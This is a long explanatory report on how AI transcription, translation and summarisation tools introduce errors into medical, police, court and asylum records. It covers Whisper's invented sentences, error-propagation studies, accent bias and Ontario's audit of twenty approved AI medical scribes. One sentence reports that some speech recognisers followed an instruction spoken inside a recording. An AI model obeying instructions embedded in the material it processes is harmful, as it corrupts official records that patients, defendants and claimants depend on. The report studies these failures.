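# AI transcription and translation in medical, police, court and asylum records

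## How speech becomes an official record

AI transcription tools turn recorded speech into text, and AI translation tools turn speech or text from one language into another. Doctors, police forces, courts and asylum authorities use them to produce official records, which are the documents an institution treats as its account of what someone said, such as a clinical note, a witness statement, a court transcript or the record of an asylum interview. People who were not in the room then act on these records. An error in one can change a treatment, a prosecution or an asylum claim unless somebody checks it against the source recording (the original audio or video).

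Typing out speech by hand takes four to ten times as long as the recording lasts, according to figures cited in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026). Current software can often finish in less than a hundredth of the recording's length. The accuracy of the text depends on a series of steps: recording, speech recognition, speaker attribution, translation where the parties do not share a language, a summary by a language model, human review, and filing. Few records go through all seven. For example, a verbatim court transcript needs no summary, and most medical consultations need no translation.

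### One sentence through the steps

In an invented example, a passenger at a traffic stop tells an officer, "I couldn't see, but I think his gum was in the car." The table lists the main types of error and how each could change this sentence.

| Type of error | What the record might contain |
|---|---|
| Wrong word | I couldn't see, but I think his **gun** was in the car. |
| Changed pronoun | I couldn't see, but I think **my** gum was in the car. |
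| Lost negation | I **could** see, but I think his gum was in the car. |
| Lost hedge | I couldn't see, but his gum was in the car. |
| Omission | I think his gum was in the car. |
| Wrong speaker | The correct words, under the driver's name. |
| Hallucination (content with no basis in the source) | The correct words, followed by "He told me to keep quiet about it." |

Errors can start with the recording. Traffic noise, distance from the microphone and two people talking at once all remove information that no later step can recover, although software may well insert words in its place.

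Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns the recording into text by estimating which speech sounds occurred and choosing the most probable sequence of words, given those sounds and the language patterns in its training data. Older systems used an acoustic model for sounds and a separate language model for word sequences, while many current ones combine the two in a single network. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of language prediction in which a model might assign "fence" a 5% chance of following "the dog jumped over the". Such predictions matter most when the audio is unclear. "Gum" and "gun" differ only in their last consonant, which may be hard to distinguish on a noisy road. The choice then depends on the surrounding words, and "gun" is probably more likely in a conversation with the police. A fluent transcript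 is therefore not evidence of an accurate one, because the software produces well-formed sentences whether or not the audio was clear.

Harrington and colleagues tested CrisperWhisper, a variant of OpenAI's Whisper, on five-minute extracts of relaxed conversation from thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester, recorded in a quiet room with neck-worn microphones. The developers have since replaced that version of CrisperWhisper with a second one. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. Of the 1,341 errors, 59% were wrong words, 37% were missing words and 4% were added words. The software replaced pronouns more often than any other class of word ("both of us" became "both of you"), and in one case it changed "I did look at that" to "I didn't look at that". About half of the wrong words produced nonsense, which a careful reader can catch. But 26.5% of the wrong words made sense in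 context and sounded similar to what was said, yet changed the meaning.

Omissions are even harder to detect. One of these transcripts left out eleven seconds of speech, around fifty words. The researchers also found 69 passages that they could not make out; the software supplied words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap. Outright hallucination was rare in this material, and the closest case was one repeated utterance. However, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reported invented phrases or sentences in roughly 1% of the transcriptions Whisper produced in 2023.

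Speaker attribution, which engineers call diarization, is the task of working out who said which words. A typical system finds the stretches that contain speech, computes a numerical profile of the voice in each one and groups similar profiles together. The standard measure, diarization error rate, adds up the time when the software missed speech, marked speech where there was none, or assigned speech to the wrong person. *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems. The best, a commercial product from PyannoteAI, had an error rate of 11.2%. Most errors across the systems lasted about a third of a second and came at the start or end of someone's turn, so the error rate overstates how often words are attributed to the wrong person.

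Police recordings are harder to transcribe accurately. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports an error rate of 44.7% on body-worn camera audio, of which 7.7 points were speech assigned to the wrong person. *AI vs. human transcription*, in the *Journal of Experimental Criminology*, compared AI transcripts of 176 body-camera videos from a large US police department with human-edited versions. The AI captured much of the same wording but was noticeably worse at identifying speakers, especially in encounters with several people. Such mistakes matter out of proportion to their number. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (Vispute, Mishra and Saxena, 2026) points out that a misattributed word can attach a fact or a commitment to the wrong person, rather than just losing information as a missing word does.

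If the passenger speaks another language, machine translation comes next. A translation model processes the source sentence, then generates the translation piece by piece, each time selecting a probable continuation based on the source and the output so far. Sometimes the target language requires a detail that the source doesn't specify. In Spanish, the passenger might say "su chicle", which can mean his, her, their or your gum, and the English translation has to use one of these. A human interpreter can ask whose gum it was, but a translation model ordinarily outputs the most likely pronoun without any sign that the Spanish was ambiguous.

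A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, may then condense the conversation into a note or statement. It too writes by choosing probable next words, here based on the transcript and an instruction to summarise. A summary leaves things out, and a hedge such as "I think" is easy to drop. The nearest measurement comes from summaries of scientific research rather than interviews. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared research abstracts with summaries by ten models. Summaries by six of the models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, were significantly more likely than the original texts to state conclusions in general terms. The Claude models tested, versions 2, 3.5 and 3.7, showed no significant difference. Overgeneral conclusions were 76% less likely when the researchers set the models' "temperature", which controls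 how much chance enters the choice of words, to zero.

A human reviewer is supposed to catch these errors before anyone relies on the text. Some reviewers compare the text with the recording, but others only read it through, and reading alone cannot reveal that the speaker said "gum" where the transcript has "gun". Even reviewers who listen can miss errors, because people tend to hear a word they have just read. Harrington and colleagues, all trained in phonetics, missed several errors in their first rounds of correction. They made their reference transcripts by correcting the software's output, so any error they missed was counted as correct, and the true error rate may be somewhat above 10%.

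The draft becomes the official record when it is filed. If the institution then deletes the source recording, nobody can check the record against it anymore.

### Word error rate and its limits

Developers usually sum up the accuracy of speech recognition in one number, the word error rate (WER). A person first prepares a correct reference transcript. Software then lines up the two texts and counts the differences:

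WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. Harrington and colleagues report that the best systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking, had a rate of about 4.4% on November 25, 2026, with about 2% on speech read aloud and 5 to 12% on spontaneous speech. Around 2005, the best systems made errors in 20 to 30% of words.

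The formula gives every word the same weight. The passenger's sentence has twelve words. If the software outputs "gun" for "gum", that is one substitution, so the WER is 1/12, or about 8%, and the record now places a weapon in the car. If the only difference is instead "could not" for "couldn't", the meaning is unchanged, but under a strict count, this is one substitution and one insertion, so the WER is twice as high, at 2/12, or about 17%.

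Many testers standardise spelling and contractions before they count errors, which removes the second problem but not the first. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) proposes using a language model to judge what share of utterances lose their meaning. This is closer to what a court or clinic needs to know, but it requires trusting another model. An institution choosing a product with a low WER will have fewer errors to find, but it can't tell from the WER whether those errors fall on "um" or on "not".

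### How errors compound

If recognition, translation and summary each handle a statement correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that the statement comes through all three intact is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. The 95% figure is illustrative, not measured. In practice the errors are not independent. A mumbled sentence is hard to recognize and leaves the translation model with garbled input, and a later step sometimes corrects an earlier error.

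Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026), in *SAUCE*, followed errors through a chain of this kind. They took telephone conversations in Arabic, Spanish, Mandarin and Russian, transcribed them with Whisper large-v3, translated them into English with NLLB-200, and had GPT-4o write 200-word summaries. These are older systems by late 2026. For comparison, GPT-4o also summarised human translations of the same calls. In the summary of the human translation of one Spanish call, a man named Carlos received no assistance during a visit. When a correct transcript was translated by machine, he was described as "not receiving much attention". When the transcription was also done by machine, the summary referred to the "lack of interest shown by Carlos". This last summary wrongly presents Carlos as the one who was indifferent, but all three read fluently.

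Across the whole test, the share of important facts that reached the summary fell by nearly half when both kinds of error were present. The conversation still supported mostly above 90% of the statements in the summaries, because GPT-4o used vaguer wording when its input was poor. That figure is probably too high, though. The researchers used a second model to judge whether a conversation supported a statement, and when they tested it on full conversations at the same setting, it correctly rejected only about 40% of unsupported statements. Most of its failures were on statements where someone had swapped the tense or the speaker, as in many of the errors in the table above.

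Using a stronger language model to process the transcript does not seem to make up for speech recognition errors. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, found that these errors reduced the performance of strong and weak models on spoken questions by a similar proportion, which suggests that the information was already missing from the transcript. In a test on Telugu, a language of southern India, *VākQA* (2026) reports that the software replaced the word for ringworm with an unrelated word that sounded like it. Asked for a cause, the model answered "heat", whereas it had answered "fungus" when given the correct text. In that comparison, 11.9% of questions got worse answers from the machine transcript than from the correct text, and 4.8% got better ones.

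Engineers can shorten the chain by having one model work directly from the audio. *VoxSumm* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro summarised and translated spoken news better from the audio than as the last step in a chain, but the chain used another company's speech recognition model, which may explain part of the gap. Skipping the transcript also leaves a reviewer with less to check.

### Why accuracy differs between speakers

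An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of speakers. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers in the United States. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. If a transcript with at least half its words wrong counts as useless, 23% of the transcripts for Black speakers were useless, against 1.6% for white speakers. They also found a gap when members of both groups said identical phrases, which vocabulary and grammar could not explain. They concluded that the models handled Black speakers' pronunciation poorly, probably because the training data contained too little of their speech.

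Those systems are long out of date, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and November 2025 on eight sets of recordings, comparing a standard American or British accent with the accent that fared worst in each set. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points of WER for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese-accented English, and it narrowed significantly over the period in only two of the eight sets. Choosing the worst accent in each set maximises the gap, but most of the recordings were of people reading prepared sentences aloud, which is easier to transcribe than a frightened person's account of an assault. One likely reason for the slow progress is that developers seldom test a range of accents. Only 12 of 61 evaluations in the systems' own technical reports explicitly considered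 one.

Particular features of a dialect can cause transcription errors. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examines two such features in 10,036 utterances. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy", raised the error rate of the whole utterance. Dropping the last consonant of a word like "test" mostly affected that word alone. Larger or better-trained versions of the same model made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the extra errors tied to these features. Names and religious terms also cause errors. In the Bradford and Leicester recordings, CrisperWhisper transcribed "Gurdwara", a Sikh place of worship, correctly once in three attempts and turned "Gurmukhi", the script used for Punjabi, into "good monkey".

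Speech impairments add long pauses and unusual rhythms, which current systems handle badly. Systems also do worse with low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech for training, because recognition, attribution and translation all depend on examples. *Indic DiarBench* (2026) tested systems on conversations in Indian languages. Sarvam, a specialised product from an Indian company, had a diarization error rate of 16.0%, against 74.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o made many errors in attributed words, particularly in the languages with the fewest resources. Poor audio, which is often a problem at a roadside or on a busy ward, adds to these difficulties.

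### Why institutions adopt the tools

The main attraction of AI transcription is that it saves time. Doctors, police officers and probation officers spend much of the working day writing up what people told them. Britain's Ministry of Justice has built a tool, Justice Transcribe, that transcribes and summarises probation meetings. According to the *AI Action Plan Explorer* from the ministry's Justice AI Unit, more than 12,000 probation officers have access to the tool, and it summarised over 1.5 million meetings between October 7, 2025 and September 14, 2026. The unit reports that note-taking time fell by 75% in early pilot results, and quotes an officer who saw ten people in one day and, for the first time, finished every note before going home. The ministry regularly publishes the number of meetings and an estimate of the hours saved but, as Harrington, Wormald and Buckley observe, no measure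 of accuracy. Time spent checking and correcting would reduce the saving.

Courts and tribunals also have backlogs. Judges in the chamber that hears British immigration and asylum appeals have tried live AI transcription in place of handwritten notes, and the Justice AI Unit reports that they prepared decisions faster. Victims of crime in England and Wales have had to pay hundreds and sometimes thousands of pounds for a transcript of their own case, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain to test AI for court transcripts*. The ministry is also studying whether its tool could lower that price while meeting the accuracy that courts require.

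The pressure to use machine translation comes from a shortage of interpreters. Someone has to find, book and pay an interpreter, and for a rare language, at night or in a small town, there may be nobody available. A translation app is already on the officer's phone. When there is no interpreter, the realistic alternatives to the app are often waiting a long time, asking a relative to interpret, or having no conversation.

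## Whisper and the sentences nobody said

OpenAI released its speech recognition model Whisper in September 2022. Anyone can download it and build it into a product, and within two years it was running in call centres, voice assistants and software that writes up medical consultations. In 2023 it was more accurate than competing services, but it sometimes added whole sentences that nobody had said.

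### The Careless Whisper study

*Careless Whisper*, a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, was the first large outside test of this problem. It used recordings from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group without it. Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it harder to express oneself in speech. Interviewers had asked the 437 speakers to talk about their lives, retell a fairy tale or describe a series of pictures. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of recordings into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, 5,335 from people with aphasia and 7,805 from the control group. Only researchers can access the archive, so its recordings were probably not in Whisper's training data.

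The researchers sent every segment to OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023, expecting invented text to differ each time. A program picked out segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and Whisper had written more than the speaker said. The researchers checked these by hand. In one segment the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April Whisper added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", and in May it added an instruction about egg wash. This method misses hallucinations that were the same both times, so the count is probably too low.

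The check confirmed hallucinations in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Some of these segments had hallucinations in only one of the two runs, so the share of transcripts was lower, at 312 out of about 26,000, or 1.2%. The rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group, a difference of about one in every 200 segments. A similar gap remained when the researchers compared speakers matched on age, gender, education and other characteristics.

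The researchers judged 38% of the 312 hallucinations harmful and sorted them into three overlapping categories:

- **Violence (19%)** covers physical violence, sexual innuendo and stereotypes about groups of people. After a speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, Whisper added that "he killed a number of people".
- **Inaccurate associations (13%)** are invented names, relationships or illnesses.
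- **False authority (8%)** means text that sounds like a video presenter or newsreader, thanks viewers or sends the reader to a website.

These are judgements about the effects the words could have in a real record. Nobody had used the transcripts to make a decision about the speakers.

The researchers also ran the 187 segments through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI between April 2023 and January 2024, and found no comparable hallucinations. They concluded that the problem was, at the time, specific to OpenAI. But the comparison favours the competitors, because the researchers had chosen segments on which Whisper failed, and a competitor might have failed on others.

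When the researchers tested the 187 segments on Whisper again in December 2023, only 12 still produced hallucinations. Of the 187, 125 had produced hallucinations in both earlier runs, so luck can't explain the drop. The researchers credited an update that OpenAI made in late November. In a random sample of 250 segments from the full set, they found one new hallucination.

### Why Whisper invents text

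Koenecke and colleagues proposed two causes: pauses in the recording, and a model that writes whatever text is likely to come next.

The study's evidence linking pauses to hallucinations was suggestive. On average, 41% of each segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% in the control group. But within each group, the segments that produced hallucinations had only slightly more silence than the rest (42.4% compared with 40.6% for speakers with aphasia).

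A later experiment gives much stronger support. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) took 80 recordings that Whisper large-v3 had transcribed correctly and added background sounds before or after the speech. With one second of added sound, 0.3% of the transcripts contained a loop or a phrase from the researchers' list of known hallucinations. The figure rose to 11.9% with ten seconds and 44.5% with thirty. Silence had nearly the same effect as noise. Whisper processes audio in 30-second stretches, and the researchers suspect that the extra rules it applies to longer recordings add to the problem.

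The other proposed cause is how Whisper works. Its encoder converts the audio into numbers, and its decoder writes the transcript piece by piece and estimates whether there is any speech to transcribe. When the audio is unclear, the decoder relies mostly on patterns in the training data, as with "gum" and "gun". When Barański and colleagues gave Whisper 301,317 clips without any speech, it wrote text for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up 35% of these outputs, which the researchers attribute to video transcripts in the training data.

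Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, traced much of the problem to particular "attention heads" in the decoder, the components that determine which earlier pieces of text influence the next one. Whisper large-v3 normally wrote text for 99.97% of city-noise clips, but with three of the twenty heads switched off, it did so for 24.1%. A recogniser of a different design, which matches short slices of sound to text instead of composing a transcript, wrote something for 13.5% of the same clips.

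Text generation makes hallucination much more likely when nobody is speaking, but other designs also hallucinate. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) compared models on recordings that contain speech. A language model classed 4.5% of Whisper large-v3's transcripts of medical dialogues as hallucinated, against 12.0% and 13.7% for two recognisers without a text-generating decoder. On speech from the US Supreme Court, Whisper's rate was 15.4%. The language model agreed with human judges 60% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 71% of the time. Across the models, hallucination rose as the recordings became less like the audiobook speech on which recognisers do best.

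Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, looked for the point at which two other recognisers stop tracking the audio. Bypassing the last block of the encoder changed the output for nearly every utterance, while bypassing blocks in the middle had little effect. A recogniser can therefore stop tracking the audio before it writes any text, although the researchers call this a precondition for hallucination and not its complete origin.

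### How Whisper reached hospitals

In October 2024 the Associated Press published *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, by Burke and Schellmann. Hilke Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*, so the article and the paper are not fully independent. The reporters interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and academics. One researcher found hallucinations in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings he inspected, and a developer found them in nearly all of his 26,000 transcripts.

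These figures look very different from 1%, but *Careless Whisper* counted segments averaging about ten seconds. If each ten seconds had an independent 1% chance of a hallucination, a fifteen-minute consultation would have a 60% chance of containing at least one, and an hour-long meeting a 97% chance. This is only a rough illustration, because the risk depends on how much silence and noise a recording contains.

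The article's main hospital example was a tool built by Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States. Nabla had trained Whisper further on medical language and used it to transcribe and summarise consultations. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the tool, including Children's Hospital Los Angeles, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed seven million visits. OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts" where inaccuracy could seriously affect the outcome.

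Nabla also deleted the original audio, for what its chief technology officer, Martin Raison, called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." A doctor who reads the note right after the visit may well notice a drug that nobody mentioned, but a patient who disputes the note a year later has no recording to check it against.

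Nabla replied that no model is perfect, that it knew Whisper could hallucinate and was working on the problem, and that clinicians had to edit and approve each note. OpenAI said it appreciated the researchers' findings, was continually studying how to reduce hallucinations and used feedback when it updated its models.

The article reported no hallucinations from Nabla's tool and no injured patients. The invented drug it described, "hyperactivated antibiotics", came from a Whisper transcript that Nabla's tool did not produce. Consultations are confidential, so outsiders could not tell how often such errors reached medical records. The hallucination rates for ordinary Whisper may not apply to Nabla's version, because further training can raise or lower them.

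### Fixes and their costs

The simplest fix is to remove silence and noise before Whisper processes the recording. When Barański and colleagues did this with a speech detector called SileroVAD, the share of transcripts with detected hallucinations fell from 21.3% to 0.2%. Word error rate, which can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors, fell from 104.8% to 8.0%. But speech detectors also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which a version of SileroVAD classified only 61% of environmental sound clips correctly.

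Software can also delete known hallucinations, such as "thanks for watching", after transcription. In the same experiment, this reduced detected hallucinations to zero, but deletion and detection used the same list of phrases. A hallucination that wasn't on the list would be neither deleted nor counted.

Other researchers change the model itself. Wang and colleagues retrained only the three troublesome attention heads, using 105 hours of noise paired with empty transcripts. Whisper then wrote text for 15.5% of the city-noise clips, and its word error rate on clear speech rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%. Retraining the whole decoder in the same way almost eliminated both the hallucinations and Whisper's ability to transcribe speech. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) adjusted the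 encoder's internal signals as it ran, without changing the model's weights. This cut Whisper large-v3's hallucination rate on non-speech audio from 86.9% to 27.3%.

In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) tested a way to reduce invented text. They compared the decoder's internal signals on noise that triggered invented text with its signals on noise that did not, and removed the difference whenever Whisper estimated that there might be no speech. Averaged over three sizes of Whisper and three sets of clips, the hallucination rate fell from 31.3% to 3.7%. But Whisper then rejected between 0.4% and 10% of clips that contained speech, depending on the model and the recordings. A witness statement transcribed this way would have fewer invented sentences but could be missing real ones. The researchers suggest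 marking doubtful passages for a person to check instead of deleting them.

### What has improved by late 2026

Whisper without these fixes still invents text. In their September 2026 paper, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala report that large-v3 wrote text for 21% to 76% of non-speech clips, depending on the dataset, even with its built-in filter on. According to its *Speech to text* guide, OpenAI will shut down its hosted version, whisper-1, on February 26, 2027, but copies that hospitals or software companies have downloaded will keep working.

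OpenAI's later models hallucinate less. A December 2025 version of gpt-4o-mini-transcribe produced 89% fewer hallucinations than whisper-1, according to OpenAI figures reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new models for its Realtime API*. OpenAI is now retiring that model too and recommends its successor, gpt-transcribe.

Some current speech recognisers built around large language models rarely hallucinate on clear speech. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) tested six recent ones and found that they hallucinated in at most 0.014% of samples on English benchmarks, or about one in 7,000. The rates were higher, at 0.3% to 1.8%, on speech that switches between languages, which is common in interviews with migrants.

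Poor audio remains a problem. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) found low hallucination rates for two models, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B, on the cleaner of two sets of recordings, but rates of up to 20% on noisy telephone conversations. Studies define hallucination differently, so these percentages are more useful for judging the effect of recording conditions than for ranking the products.

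Hallucination is not specific to OpenAI's models. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people listen to 3,611 clips from company earnings calls and mark invented text in the output of four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models. Each of the seven hallucinated on between 21% and 44% of the clips. The researchers had chosen clips on which the systems disagreed, so these are not everyday rates, and many of the hallucinations were as short as "you" or "okay". Still, a language model rated more than a quarter of each system's hallucinations as severe, meaning they changed or contradicted what the speaker said. The human transcripts supplied with the recordings often contained mistakes too.

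Automatic detection of hallucinations is not yet good enough to replace listening to the recording. The best detector in *HALAS* found 58.5% of the clips on which Whisper large-v3 had hallucinated, and nearly half of its alarms were false. Word error rate doesn't reliably reveal hallucinations either, since some appeared in transcripts with an error rate of only about 6%.

Newer systems can also fail in new ways. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) collected cases in which recognisers translated speech instead of transcribing it, or followed an instruction spoken in the recording. It selected these cases for study, so they don't show how common such failures are. Users of gpt-transcribe can supply words they expect to hear, such as the names of medicines, but OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe*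 (2026) tells them to check that the transcript doesn't include supplied words that nobody said. In a clinic, such an error could add a drug to the patient's record that neither the patient nor the doctor had mentioned.

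## Ontario's test of twenty medical scribes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note with a language model. Confidentiality keeps outsiders from checking real notes, but they can check notes from simulated consultations. The government of Ontario, Canada, used two simulated consultations to test AI scribes when choosing which to offer its doctors. All 20 systems it approved had made errors in the test.

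The results became public on May 12, 2026, in the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*. The Auditor General, Shelley Spence, had reviewed how the province's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, selected the scribes. The agency worked with the Ministry of Health and the health bodies Ontario Health and OntarioMD to draw up a list of approved companies from which clinics can buy at a discount. Doctors may also buy scribes from companies not on the list.

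### The two consultations

Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Each company ran the recordings through its own system and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. Spence's office reviewed the evaluators' comments but did not repeat the test. Its report does not give the companies' names, the software versions or the date of the test. *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026) says the test took place in 2024.

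| Error in the notes | Approved systems |
|---|---|
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Hallucinated, for example by adding blood tests or a referral for therapy | 9 of 20 |
| Missed key mental health details in at least one consultation | 17 of 20 |
| Missed mental health issues or key details about them in both consultations | 6 of 20 |

Some hallucinations concerned the patient's condition, not just the treatment plan. Scribes recorded "no masses found", or that the patient had anxiety, when nobody had discussed either. A later doctor who reads "no masses found" may see no reason to examine the patient again.

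The audit's own chart of these results gives 6 of 20 for incomplete information, not 17, because it counts only the systems that left something out in both consultations. The text below the chart also gives the 17 that did so in at least one. For hallucinations and wrong drugs, the text mentions no requirement that the error occur in both consultations. Omissions were the most common error, but a reader who sees only the chart would think they were the least common. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a summary of a meeting at which Spence presented the audit, repeats the lower figure, giving 30% as the share of systems with omissions.

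### How the systems passed

Supply Ontario chose the companies in two stages. The companies first had to declare that their systems met certain requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Those that did went on to the second stage, where evaluators scored them out of 530 points. The pass mark was 371, or 70%.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for the 20 approved companies |
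|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, excluding bias | 120 | 83 |
| Security, including risk assessments and outside audits | 93 | 55 |
| Accepting the agency's contract without changes | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of medical notes | 20 | 12 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 6 |
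| **Total** | **530** | **405** |

Accuracy made up 4% of the score, and presence in Ontario made up 30%. A company could earn more than twice as many points for accepting the contract as for accurate notes.

No criterion had a minimum score. A company that scored zero for accuracy could still get 510 points, 139 more than it needed to pass. With zero for accuracy, bias and security, it could still get 407 points (530 − 20 − 10 − 93) and pass. The average approved company scored 405 points, 12 of them for accuracy, and would have passed without those 12. Accuracy could decide the result only for companies close to the pass mark.

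A company with no presence in Ontario could earn at most 530 − 159 = 371 points, exactly the pass mark, so it would have needed full marks on everything else to pass. Heidi Health, an Australian company that claims 60% of the British market, was not among the 18 companies on Ontario's list in January 2026, according to Canadian Healthcare Network's *AI scribe colossus from Down Under gains foothold in Canada* (2026). It has since joined the list, and there is no evidence that the scoring kept it off earlier.

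### Claims that nobody verified

Supply Ontario did not require live demonstrations. Companies produced their notes offline and signed a statement that they had not edited them. A company could have run each recording several times and submitted the best note, or corrected the note by hand. If any did, the results make the systems look better than they were. But twelve companies submitted a note with the wrong drug, which suggests that many either did not select or correct their notes or did not check them carefully. Live demonstrations are practical even in a large programme. Canada Health Infoway, which has funded scribe licences for up to 10,000 clinicians across the country, used them when choosing its vendors, the C.D. Howe Institute reports.

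Checks for bias were even weaker, because Supply Ontario asked companies how they guarded against it but did not ask for test results. *Tender-20123*, its public description of the list, says that a scribe must be able to process "diverse accents", but two recordings cannot establish that. A doctor choosing from the list cannot tell which product works best for patients with a particular accent.

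Supply Ontario also relied on companies' own assurances about security. Eleven of the 20 supplied no independent security report or certificate, and five supplied no assessment of security threats and privacy risks. Even so, the agency told doctors in its *Ontario AI Scribe Program* (February 2026) that the list offered a "safe, secure, and vetted tool". Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use AI scribes, consider this reliance on companies a more important finding than the hallucinations. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn*, they call for independent verification by the agency or an outside body.

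Giancola and Vescera later found another reason to doubt vendors' claims, which they report in *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news website*. The website of one approved product, ADGScribe, carried praise from two doctors whom they could not find on any Canadian medical register. The doctors' headshots also appeared on other websites under different names. The company did not answer the reporters' questions.

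Finally, the province relied on doctors to catch the remaining errors. OntarioMD issued guidelines telling them to review each note, but the scribes did not have to include a sign-off feature in which doctors attested that they had done so. Without one, a clinic cannot easily distinguish a note that a doctor has checked from one that went straight into the patient's file. (Whether the law should require attestation is a separate question.)

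### What two consultations can show

Two consultations are too few to measure how often a scribe makes mistakes. If a system makes a dangerous error in 2% of consultations, the chance that a test of two consultations includes such an error is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. With 142 consultations, the chance is about 94%. Sebastian Fox and colleagues used that many in an August 2026 test of three commercial scribes, according to SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026). Even a perfect result on two recordings would have meant little, since a system that makes errors in 70% of consultations has a 9% chance of making none in two.

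The Ontario test is more informative because its results were bad. All 20 systems made at least one serious error on only two recordings, which would be very unlikely if such errors were rare. The evaluators also knew what the correct notes should contain.

The share of notes with an error can be lower than the share of systems that made one, because each of the 20 systems wrote two notes. Eleven systems missed key mental health details in one consultation and six in both, so 23 of the 40 notes, or 58%, lacked such details. For wrong drugs and hallucinations, the audit gives only the number of systems, so the share of notes could be anywhere from 30% to 60% for wrong drugs and from 23% to 45% for hallucinations.

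These figures can't be applied directly to doctors' offices. All the systems processed the same two recordings, so one unclear drug name could have caused many of the 12 drug errors. Some products may also use the same underlying speech recognition model and fail in the same places. Two recordings can cover only a few accents, illnesses and levels of background noise. The test also assessed only the draft notes, which a doctor who has just seen the patient may correct.

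### The government's reply

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, rejected Spence's conclusions. In a Canadian Press report carried by CJME, Crawford said that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, and that doctors using the scribes save an average of five to seven hours a week. Crawford also said the errors had arisen only in testing, "not actually in operational use with doctors".

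The test involved no real patients, but Ontario approved the same 20 companies despite the errors, and doctors had been able to buy from them since April 2025, more than a year before Crawford spoke. In June 2026, a spokesperson for the health minister told Giancola and Vescera that about 5,000 physicians in the province were using an AI scribe and that there were no known reports of patient harm. The lack of reports is only weak evidence of safety, because a doctor who relies on an incorrect note may never find out that it was wrong.

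Some doctors and consultants also thought the audit unfair. Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian healthcare, told Canadian Healthcare Technology that everyone already knew scribes from 2024 hallucinated, and that every serious deployment assumes a doctor will review the notes. *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) reports similar points from Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton. They are right that the results are weak evidence of how accurate current versions are. But the software's age does not excuse the scoring, because the agency had these results when it approved the companies.

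Doctors do catch some errors when they review the notes. Nihal Haque, a Toronto geriatrician, told Glauser that a scribe had recorded a patient from Iran as being from Iraq, and had written that a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week didn't drink. Haque corrected both errors immediately. But nothing in the text reminds a doctor of what is missing, and omissions were the most common error in Ontario's test.

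### Supply Ontario's response

Five of the audit's ten recommendations were for Supply Ontario. The agency agreed to four and accepted the other, recommendation 5, only in part.

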